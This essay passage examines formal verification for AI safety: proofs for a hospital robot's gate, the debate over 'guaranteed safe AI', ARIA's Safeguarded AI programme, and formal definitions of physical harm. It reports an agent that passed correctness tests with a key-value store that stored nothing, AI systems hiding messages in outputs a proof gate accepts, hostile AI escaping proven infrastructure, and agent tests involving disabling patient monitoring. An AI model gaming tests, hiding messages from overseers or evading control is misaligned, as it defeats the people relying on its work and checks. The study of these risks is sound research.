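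At Warsaw, W was false. The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast and slightly banked. The right leg touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg followed about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the left leg carried no load, so the reversers stayed locked. The software would also have raised the spoilers if the wheels had been turning faster than 72 knots, but they skimmed over the water without reaching that speed. The plane ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but also listed the design of the braking systems as a factor.

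The software met S, so proving that it did would have changed nothing. The problem was the meaning of "on the ground". To the pilots, it meant that the plane's wheels had touched the runway, while the software required both legs to carry 6.3 tonnes. Zave and Jackson ask engineers to give every such term a designation, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as an informal description of what the term means in the environment.

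W combines two claims, and only the second failed. A plane with 6.3 tonnes on each leg is on the runway, so the reversers could not open in flight. But a plane on the runway doesn't always have that load on each leg. The designers had accepted that the load test could miss a real landing, and that error mattered at Warsaw. A lower threshold would release the reversers sooner after a lopsided landing but leave less margin against a false reading in the air. Engineers have to choose the threshold from measurements of real landings, because they can't derive it from S.

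### Fidelity and adequacy

For the hospital robot, W includes the claim that the recorded distance to the nearest person is never greater than the true one. This has to stay true while people move about and the robot acts. Ciliberto and colleagues built that into their definition of fidelity. As before, ρ(w, s) means that the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w. Write E(w, s, w′, s′) if an operation that starts in world w with record s can lead to world w′ and record s′ at some moment while it runs, including through changes that other people make. Fidelity requires that

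ρ(w, s) and E(w, s, w′, s′) ⟹ ρ(w′, s′),

and that the contract starts only with a record that describes the world. Adequacy is the implication given earlier, that ρ(w, s) and C(s) together entail Safe(w).

Their Theorem 3, on world safety, combines fidelity and adequacy with Theorem 1, which established that the recorded state always complies with the contract. If the four assumptions of Theorem 1, fidelity, and adequacy all hold, then Safe(w) is true at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent. The proof is another induction. The record describes the world at the start, and every operation preserves this, so the record always describes the world. Since the record also always complies with the contract, adequacy implies that the world is always safe.

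In one of their worked examples, a payment ledger, adequacy is simple arithmetic:

money charged ≤ money reserved ≤ budget.

The first inequality is what the record means, and the second is the clause that the gate enforces. The robot's version has the same shape:

true distance ≥ recorded distance > stopping distance.

A payment service can make the first inequality true by refusing any charge above the amount reserved, but no similar rule can guarantee that a laser scanner will never miss a person.

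Fidelity can fail even when the scanner works correctly. Suppose the robot weighs 75 kilograms and its brakes apply a fixed force, which slows it by 2 metres per second squared. A nurse puts 45 kilograms of infusion bags on top. The same force now slows the robot by only 1.25 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.8 metres to stop from full speed, but its record still contains the old rate. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the gate permits full speed because the distance is more than 1.2 metres. Even if the robot brakes at once, it hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second. The gate could prevent this by weighing the load before every trip, or by always assuming the heaviest load the robot can carry.

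Adequacy can fail even when every number in the record is right. Suppose the robot is empty and a person 1.3 metres away is walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The clause d > 1.2 holds. The robot brakes at once, but the two meet after about 0.4 seconds, with the robot still moving at 1.4 metres per second, because the clause accounts for the robot's motion but not the person's. A learned model rewarded in training for fast deliveries will tend to drive as close to people as the clause allows, so it will often end up in situations where satisfying the clause doesn't prevent a collision.

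The meaning of a record determines whether fidelity or adequacy is harder to establish. A record that means "the nearest person is 3 metres away" can become false within a tenth of a second. Fidelity is easy to maintain if the record instead means "at the last scan, the nearest person was 3 metres away", because that stays true. But adequacy then requires showing that an old scan is enough to protect people now, which depends on a limit on how fast people move.

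Even a complete proof of adequacy does not show that the formula Safe expresses the protection the parties intended. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the parties must establish this too.

### What proof leaves open

In 1985, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew the general conclusion that a proof of correctness relates a program to a formal model but does not relate that model to the world. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon, so proving the software correct relative to their model would not have prevented the alarm.

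Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, apply this to software that AI agents write. They distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, from a model gap, between the conditions developers assume and the real ones. In their main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves each piece of data under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when asked.

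Both gaps contributed. The written requirements never stated that the store must keep whatever values users give it, and the test data were predictable in a way real data are not. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other. The hospital robot that blocks a doorway is an example of a requirement gap, and the one carrying an unexpected load is an example of a model gap.

Tests can also miss cases that the developers' model includes and in which the program breaks a written requirement. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. A sound proof closes it but does not narrow the requirement gap or the model gap.

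They argue that nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the general rule behind their judgement. They also learn what they want from experience. A manager might not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. Training an AI system to predict people's judgements doesn't solve this, because two such systems can make the same predictions for every past case and different ones for the next. The model gap is hard to close because no check before deployment can cover every future condition that might matter.

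Their claim applies to open surroundings, which engineers can sometimes close off. If the hospital built a service tunnel that only robots could enter, a short list of facts might describe it well enough for years. Elsewhere, they recommend an outer loop in which people watch the deployed system and use what they find to revise the requirements and the model. A rule that nobody can amend would prevent some of those revisions.

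Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield came to a similar view in 2019 by comparing the objectives people give AI systems to contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every circumstance, and almost all real contracts are incomplete. They work anyway because courts, customs and common sense supply the missing terms. A porter who has agreed to deliver blood samples will step aside for a resuscitation team, although the employment contract doesn't cover this. A gate that enforces the written terms perfectly still doesn't supply the missing ones.

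### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs can nevertheless protect people from very capable AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that this is the only path to safe control of such systems, and David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their case needs four premises:

1. People can specify the dangers precisely.
2. Someone can build a world model good enough to predict which actions lead to those dangers.
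3. People or AI systems can find proofs that an action avoids the dangers in that model.
4. Hardware and software can hold AI systems to the actions that have proofs.

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both papers, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised them in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, have replied. Neither critic opposes formal verification itself. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used program for testing software and considers verification an important part of a larger portfolio.

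### Specifying the dangers

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that "don't harm humans" is hard to specify and propose starting with easier properties, such as that a computer admits nobody without valid credentials or that an AI chip runs only in permitted places. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. Hand-written formulas for limited properties are at level 3. The paper warns that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well until a system starts optimising against it.

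Dickson objects that many of the most worrying dangers have no clear boundary. An authentic photograph can mislead people if somebody posts it out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't just require that every image be genuine. To tell whether a chatbot's answer will mislead anyone, one would have to know where people will post it and what its readers already believe.

Ammann largely concedes this, arguing that conversation in ordinary language is too open to specify and that the approach suits areas where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Engineers in those areas can list the states that a system must never enter, and they don't need to define harm in general to do so.

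This makes the premise much more plausible, but the premise then supports a narrower conclusion. Hatfield-Dodds, responding to Ammann, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility and about AI in general when discussing importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they secured critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable hope, but it gives no guarantee about a general-purpose assistant that talks to people.

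### Modelling the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also grades world models. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The bound on the speed the robot's limiter commands comes close to level 5, since it holds whatever happens in the corridor. "Never strike a person" can't reach level 5, because in some possible worlds the brakes fail.

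Dickson's most basic objection repeats Smith's point that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers formally verified parts of the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore remove about a fifth of the risk, which is well worth doing but does not guarantee a landing.

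Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can include things that never happen, as long as it leaves out nothing that does. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the actual temperature. For the robot, engineers can assume that a visitor might go in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and prove that the robot stops in time in every such case, without predicting where the visitor will walk.

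Such caution can make the robot less useful. A model that assumes too low a top speed for people is false as soon as a child runs faster, but one that allows for any sprinter may force the robot to move very slowly whenever anyone is in sight. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models that are sound in this sense and still permit useful action in complicated settings. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation and now beats most human players, although the simulation represented the rubber on the bat with just three extra springs. The robot's success shows that a crude model can be good enough to play with, but it isn't evidence of a guarantee because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody proved a limit on the simulation's error.

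The 2024 paper allows for mistakes in the model by including them in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system satisfies the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the robot takes ten steps a second for ten hours a day, it takes 360,000 steps a day. If the model's chance of being wrong, ε, is one in a million per step, the guarantee for a single day is only about 70%. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee is 99.96%. The robot will usually do better than this, since most errors in the model hurt nobody, but somebody has to estimate ε because no proof can supply it.

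Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model therefore doesn't solve the problem, because its builders still have to convince people that it matches reality, and that the effort might be better spent asking directly which dangers are worrying and why they would or wouldn't happen. Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

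Ammann and the 2024 paper recommend monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can test that. The robot could compare its actual braking with the assumed rate each time it stops, and move more slowly after the first stop that takes too long, though this protects people only if it detects the problem before a collision.

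*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives another argument that good enough models must be possible. Scenarios in which AI escapes human control usually assume that it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. But a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try, whereas a system trying to cause harm needs only one that works and can drop those whose results are hard to predict.

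### Whether known physics is enough

Omohundro believes science already has what the world model needs. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he maintains that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. The combined theory applies at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Engineers have built formal models of fluids, elastic materials and machines on this physics.

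Other participants in the debate disagreed about this. One offered to bet that some everyday phenomenon depends on physics that nobody yet understands. The same person pointed out that scientists study freezing water through experiments at every level, from molecules up to ice, to find approximations that work, rather than deriving its behaviour from quantum field theory. Another replied that an imaginary computer with unlimited processing power could calculate water's freezing point from the known theory alone, but conceded that this probably does little for formal verification.

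Safety proofs depend less on having complete laws of physics than on being able to calculate with them and knowing the starting conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Dickson adds that such facts are hard to collect. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. The hospital has a milder version of this problem. In principle, an engineer could use the laws of physics to calculate how well the robot brakes on a freshly mopped floor, but in practice the engineer measures it.

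### The DNA synthesis machine

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop this at every stage. The design program would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The 2024 paper describes a system that verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

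Hatfield-Dodds responds that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would need quantum chemistry far beyond current methods. For comparison, Dickson cites the state of the art in 2022, a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, all more complex, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

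Omohundro says the critics have misunderstood the proposal. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, since it concerns software and locks. But the 2023 paper called for designs "provably safe for humans", so the reply describes a more modest goal. In Zave and Jackson's terms, S is "make only what is on the list", R is "nobody comes to harm from the machine's products", and W has to include the claim that everything on the list is harmless. The board would base that claim on its knowledge of biology and could be wrong. The machine would also reject every new sequence until the board had examined it, which would slow medical research.

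Ammann proposes a test that would need no list. It would check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus couldn't infect anyone, and showing this wouldn't require simulating a whole body. The test is deliberately cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, whereas the 2024 paper's specification also mentions toxic chemicals. Ammann presents the test as an illustration and describes the wider defence system around it as too hard for current capabilities.

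### Finding the proofs

Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact simplifies the task, but Hatfield-Dodds considers conclusions about such an idealised network irrelevant to the real one. Omohundro and Ammann agree that nobody will verify large networks directly, and rely on a gate that checks each proposal instead. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

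Tegmark and Omohundro, who advocate this approach, predicted in 2023 that AI would soon take over the work of finding proofs in general. So far the evidence supports them, since AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long, as described earlier. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs. Dickson's main doubt is about the modelling and specifying that come first, where Dickson thinks AI will do little until it is far more capable than human experts, by which time it may be too late. Ammann expects AI to help with these steps much sooner, for instance by suggesting parts of a model and searching for cases that contradict it, while human experts check the result.

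Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that requiring proofs of safety can't be too strict. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because even the largest computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

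This is right for a computer whose every state the axioms describe, although the theorem puts no limit on how long the proof is. For a robot in a corridor, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are incomplete. If they don't include a minimum braking rate, nobody can prove that the robot stops in time, however good its brakes are. The axioms then allow a situation in which it fails to stop, but that situation might never occur.

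### Holding AI systems to the proofs

The last premise is that an AI system can act only through a gate that checks proofs. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. The wiring might differ from the design, and an online chatbot could be running anything. Dickson expects any guarantee to need continuous physical inspection. Ammann replies that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link a proof to a particular system. Attestation already does part of this, but a signature can't show that a motor matches its design.

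When a problem has several correct answers, an AI system might also pick one that conveys a hidden message or serves some purpose of its own, and the gate would let it through. Ammann suggests proving both that an answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, so it can pass on at most one bit of information. This requirement excludes most practical tasks, such as planning a delivery round, because they rarely have only one good answer.

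Hatfield-Dodds also argues that people who use only verified tools will fall behind those who use learned systems directly. The tools would also become agents, because anyone can repeatedly ask one for the best action and pass the answer to a robot. Omohundro accepts that turning a tool into an agent is easy and concludes that the surrounding infrastructure should provide the protection, with chips, laboratories and drones built to block unproven actions regardless of who requests them.

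That would take very wide adoption. One participant in the debate pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment in a hidden place, outside any proven infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge and expects the greatest danger in the years before all AI systems operate under a single proven infrastructure. A hospital can make its robots' motors respond only to the gate, but whether every owner of powerful hardware does something similar depends on law and politics.

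### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

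In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the programme's selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems for writing formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of these abilities anyway. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA decided instead to expand the programme's mathematical toolkit and extend it from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

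A second programme thesis followed in May 2026, after Ammann had become director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million once meant for training specialised models has gone to the toolkit. The programme also no longer counts on international agreement on gatekeepers, which had become less likely to come in time. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann's reasons for starting there are that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous and that earlier work, including tests of the seL4 kernel in a helicopter with people on board, has shown that verified software can withstand determined attackers.

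Dalrymple's stated reasons for the move to software were the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback that software projects give. The critics might see a retreat from the physical world to the area where formal methods have always worked best, and the move fits that reading. But neither document describes a failed attempt to model a physical system, and the thesis still includes plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. With no reported failure and the hardest cases postponed, the change of course isn't evidence either way on whether world models can be good enough.

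The lost consensus on gatekeepers is more directly relevant to the case for guaranteed safe AI, because requiring proofs for AI systems protects everyone only if nearly everyone does it. The programme set up to encourage widespread adoption no longer expects it to happen in time.

In the thesis, Ammann also agrees with the critics that the difficulty lies in the specifications and assumptions. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust depends increasingly on these, and people will have to understand and check them carefully. Part of the programme therefore studies how to help them do so, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows. In fields such as climate and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of a formal epidemic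 model agree with one another, but researchers would still have to compare the model's predictions with what happens to patients.

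## Defining physical harm in a formal language

To prove that a robot harms nobody, engineers need a formula for harm. The rule "Never strike a person" doesn't define harm, because some strikes are harmless, such as a bump against a sleeve, and a robot can hurt people without touching them.

### Asimov's first law as a constraint on plans

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, translated part of this law for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. They defined two constraints on a condition C:

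- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan. This constraint overrides human orders.
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

In the paper's main example, someone tells a software agent to free up disk space. A dont-disturb constraint requires that every file either still exists or has a backup on tape. Deleting a file that has no backup would break the constraint, so the planner has to copy the file to tape first or find another way to free the space. If there is no other way, the agent refuses the order. The check is quick because the planner only compares the effects of each new action with each constraint.

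For a robot, C could be "this person is uninjured", but someone would still have to define "uninjured". "This person's skin is unbroken" is more definite, but a dont-disturb constraint on it would forbid all surgery. A restore constraint would let a surgeon cut and then stitch, but it would also let a robot cut anyone it later stitched up.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the whole starting state and that only the agent changes the world. But a hospital patient may get worse while a robot is on its rounds, and comparing the patient's condition before and after can't separate the robot's effect from the disease's. They also found no good way to cover harm through inaction. They considered a "vigilant" agent that prevents other people's violations too, but expected users to find it extremely annoying. It might tidy up while people were still working, or spend all its time looking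 for danger instead of doing its job.

### Comparing with what would have happened

Later definitions separate the robot's effect from the disease's by asking what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a chosen default action. If U measures how well off a person is, then

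harm = max(0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome)),

averaged over the possibilities if the outcome of the default action is uncertain.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, of whom 10 would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 per patient.

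In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms someone if the outcome is below this level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply this definition to the two treatments, with being cured as the default. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20 out of 100 patients die and 16 of those would have survived with Treatment 2.

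Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues would choose a different default for a doctor with a duty to treat, but they object in turn that the 16% figure attributes harm to a treatment that leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. Both figures are useful. The 0 means that Treatment 1 is no more dangerous than no treatment, and the 16% is the share of patients who die because they didn't get Treatment 2.

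A simple comparison also fails when something else would have caused the same injury. Suppose the robot knocks a patient over a second before a falling cupboard would have done so. The patient would have been no better off without the robot, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by holding other facts fixed, in this case that the cupboard hit nobody. If the robot had not moved and the cupboard had still missed, the patient would be unhurt, so the robot caused the injury. Richens and colleagues get the same result by counting only the action's direct effect, but someone has to decide when to use that method.

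### A surgeon, a car and a doorway

Suppose a surgeon operates to remove an inflamed appendix that would otherwise kill the patient. Full health without a scar counts as 1, recovery with a scar as 0.9, and death as 0. With no operation as the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives max(0, 0 − 0.9) = 0, so the cut does no harm. Counting only the direct effect of the cut, and ignoring the burst appendix it prevents, gives a harm of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a gate that blocked every direct harm would block the operation.

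Beckers and colleagues classify such a cut as harm if the default utility is 1 and their causal model represents the bursting of the appendix separately. They don't classify it as "strict harm", because the patient would have been worse off without it. They reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, lightly injuring its driver. The driver claims that a warning would have made it possible to avoid both crashes. If the driver is right and the model includes "warn the driver" among the car's options, the verdict changes to strict harm.

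Suppose a car is about to hit one person, swerves and hits another. If staying in lane is the default action, swerving counts as harming the second person, but staying counts as harming nobody, even though the car would run over the first person. This is a serious flaw in using a default action without care. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, either choice harms whoever gets hit. That seems right, but a gate that refused every harmful action would reject both, and the car would still hit someone. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes the same limitation of "do no harm" as a principle.

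Adding up the harm favours swerving if five people are in the car's lane and one is beside it. Beckers and colleagues point out that adding up harm also avoids a problem with maximising total wellbeing, which could justify killing one healthy person to provide organs for five patients. If the default is everyone's current state of health, leaving the healthy person alone harms nobody. But they warn that a plain sum ignores whether the harm falls unfairly on a few people, so they suggest a penalty for policies that concentrate it on an identifiable group, which can be a single person. Whether the car swerves would then depend on which groups its designers list and how large they make the penalty.

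Finally, suppose the robot that stops in a doorway for a visitor blocks an ambulance crew, and a patient the crew would have saved dies. The robot did no harm if the default action is stopping, but the harm is 1 if the default is backing out of the doorway. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the stop as harm if the default utility is that of a patient who survives, since backing out would have saved the patient.

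That definition counts omissions as harm, but it may count too many. Richens and colleagues imagine a woman who decides not to give a man her golf clubs. She doesn't know that a robber will attack him unless he is holding one. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, she has harmed him. A second robot standing idle upstairs would also have harmed the patient if it could have fetched a defibrillator in time.

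These definitions help investigators explain why they disagree about an accident. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the version with a default utility an appealing starting point for safety specifications. But a gate would need information about what would have happened otherwise, which outcome statistics alone can't provide, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. Richens and colleagues calculated the harm from the drug aripiprazole using a statistical model built from clinical trials. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut the harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The robot in the doorway would need a causal model of emergency calls, the crew's route and the patient's heart.

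Richens and colleagues also prove that designers can't leave the comparison out. Under mild conditions, any objective that scores only the situation, action and outcome will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances, even if the system retrains.

### Young's incompleteness argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more general claim, that a complete specification of harm is impossible if harm is defined outside the system. Let O be whether a given case is really harmful, and S the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O before anyone sees the verdict, so an even chance of harm gives 1 bit. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young states that whenever H(O) > 0,

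I(O; S) < H(O).

Young derives this from harm's being external and from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about their source. But the conclusion doesn't follow. By definition,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. The strict inequality therefore holds only if some uncertainty remains, which is what Young needs to prove. Suppose a hospital counts only broken bones as harm, and half of its cases involve one. H(O) is 1 bit. If X-rays always show a break, the rule "the X-ray shows a break" settles every case, so I(O; S) is also 1 bit. The data processing inequality allows this. If "external" means that no specification can settle every case, the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means only that people decide what counts as harm, the X-ray rule is a counterexample.

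A weaker version does work. Let X be everything the system can record. The verdict depends only on X, so

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X).

If the same record can belong to both a harmful and a harmless case, then H(O | X) > 0 and no specification based on such records is complete. Suppose half of the robot's records show it driving into someone, which is always harmful, and half show it stopped in a doorway, which is harmful half the time. H(O) is then about 0.81 bits, and a rule can supply at most 0.31 bits. Young's conclusion is therefore probably true of most real robots, because their sensors miss things and people disagree about harm.

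An incomplete rule can still be safe. In this example, a rule against driving into people or stopping in doorways would prevent all the harm but also forbid harmless stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the available actions.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about people's values a reward function needs in order to be safe. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a broken left arm is bad would reveal nothing about a broken right arm. Physical injuries are much more regular than that, so a short rule may cover many of them.

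### Distance, force and pressure

Young proposes limiting a machine's speed, force and reach in hardware, whatever its software does. Such limits replace harm with something measurable, which can lead to serious mistakes if people forget the difference. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, an expert on rescue robots recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's first law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources.

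Engineers usually define physical harm in terms of distance, force or pressure. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), covers all three for robots that work near people. Hospital delivery robots are not industrial robots, but engineers can measure the same quantities for them.

A separation rule has to allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's. If the person walks towards the robot at speed u until it has stopped, the required distance is

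d > u(t + v/b) + vt + v²/2b.

For the hospital robot at 2 metres per second and a person walking at 1.5, this gives 1.65 + 1.2 = 2.85 metres. In many corridors, the robot would have to slow down whenever it passed anyone.

A force rule permits contact but limits how hard it can be. In a simple calculation that treats the contact as a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

F = v√(μk),

where μ depends on the two masses and is 37.5 kilograms if the robot and the person each weigh 75. With an illustrative stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 200 newtons, the robot could travel at only 0.2 metres per second. A much softer bumper, with a stiffness of 1,000, would allow about 1 metre per second, but it would have to give by 20 centimetres.

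Pressure is force divided by area. A push of 100 newtons over 50 square centimetres gives 2 newtons per square centimetre, but the same push from a corner of half a square centimetre gives 200. The standard's limits differ between parts of the body. Its pressure limits draw on tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they may be too high for a frail patient.

### Rules about fault

For cars, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines in mathematical terms how a car must drive so as not to be at fault in an accident. For a car at speed v behind another at speed u, the minimum distance is

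vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B.

The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time t and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with t = 1 second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum safe distance between them is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that the aim is to prove mathematically that obeying the rules prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for cars driving one behind another. But the general guarantee depends on other road users. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. If a cyclist runs a red light and the car can't stop in time, the cyclist is injured even if the car is not to blame.

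One of RSS's informal rules is that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. In the swerving case, the car therefore shouldn't swerve into a bystander, even to save someone in its lane.

Each of these substitutes misses some harms and forbids some acts that are harmless or even helpful:

| Rule | A harm it misses | A harmless or helpful act it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a separation distance | A visitor trips over the parked robot | Passing close to a nurse who has seen the robot and is standing still |
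| Limit contact force | A gentle push sends a patient down the stairs | Chest compressions during a cardiac arrest |
| Limit contact pressure | A wide, padded bumper crushes someone against a wall | An injection |
| RSS | A passenger falls when the car brakes hard and hits nothing | Driving 40 metres behind another car at 20 metres per second when it never brakes |

Combining the rules helps with some of these cases. For example, a force limit would cover the padded bumper. But the robot would then have to avoid everything that any one of the rules forbids, so it could do less.

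### Harm through other people and machines

None of these rules applies to an agent that only writes text or sends commands. Suppose an AI assistant writes a prescription for ten times the correct dose, a nurse trusts it, and a pump delivers the drug. The patient may die even though nothing exceeded a limit on speed or force.

Researchers now test whether AI agents will do this type of harm. One of the harms in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) is using a restricted control to switch off a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. In a test used in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an agent can send an override code that prevents a person's rescue. Under the grading instructions, this is harmful only if the agent understands what the code does. An agent that sends the code believing it will bring help is graded "not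 harmful", even though the person dies. That makes sense for a test of intent, but a specification meant to keep people alive has to rule out sending the code whether or not the agent understands it.

An agent can also injure people through software it writes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It separates harm to people caused by the product code from harm the agent causes by acting on the company's own systems. Formal verification can help with the code, since a proof about a program holds regardless of what the program's author intended.

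The definitions based on what would have happened do cover indirect harm. For the prescription, they ask how the patient would have fared if the assistant had written the correct dose. The answer depends on whether the nurse would have noticed the error, so the causal model has to include the nurse. A gate could avoid this difficulty by checking the prescription itself, for example by requiring

dose ≤ maximum dose per kilogram × patient's weight.

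This works for orders with fixed fields if the weight on record is right, but not for a message telling the nurse that the patient has no allergies, because the gate can't check whether the message is true.

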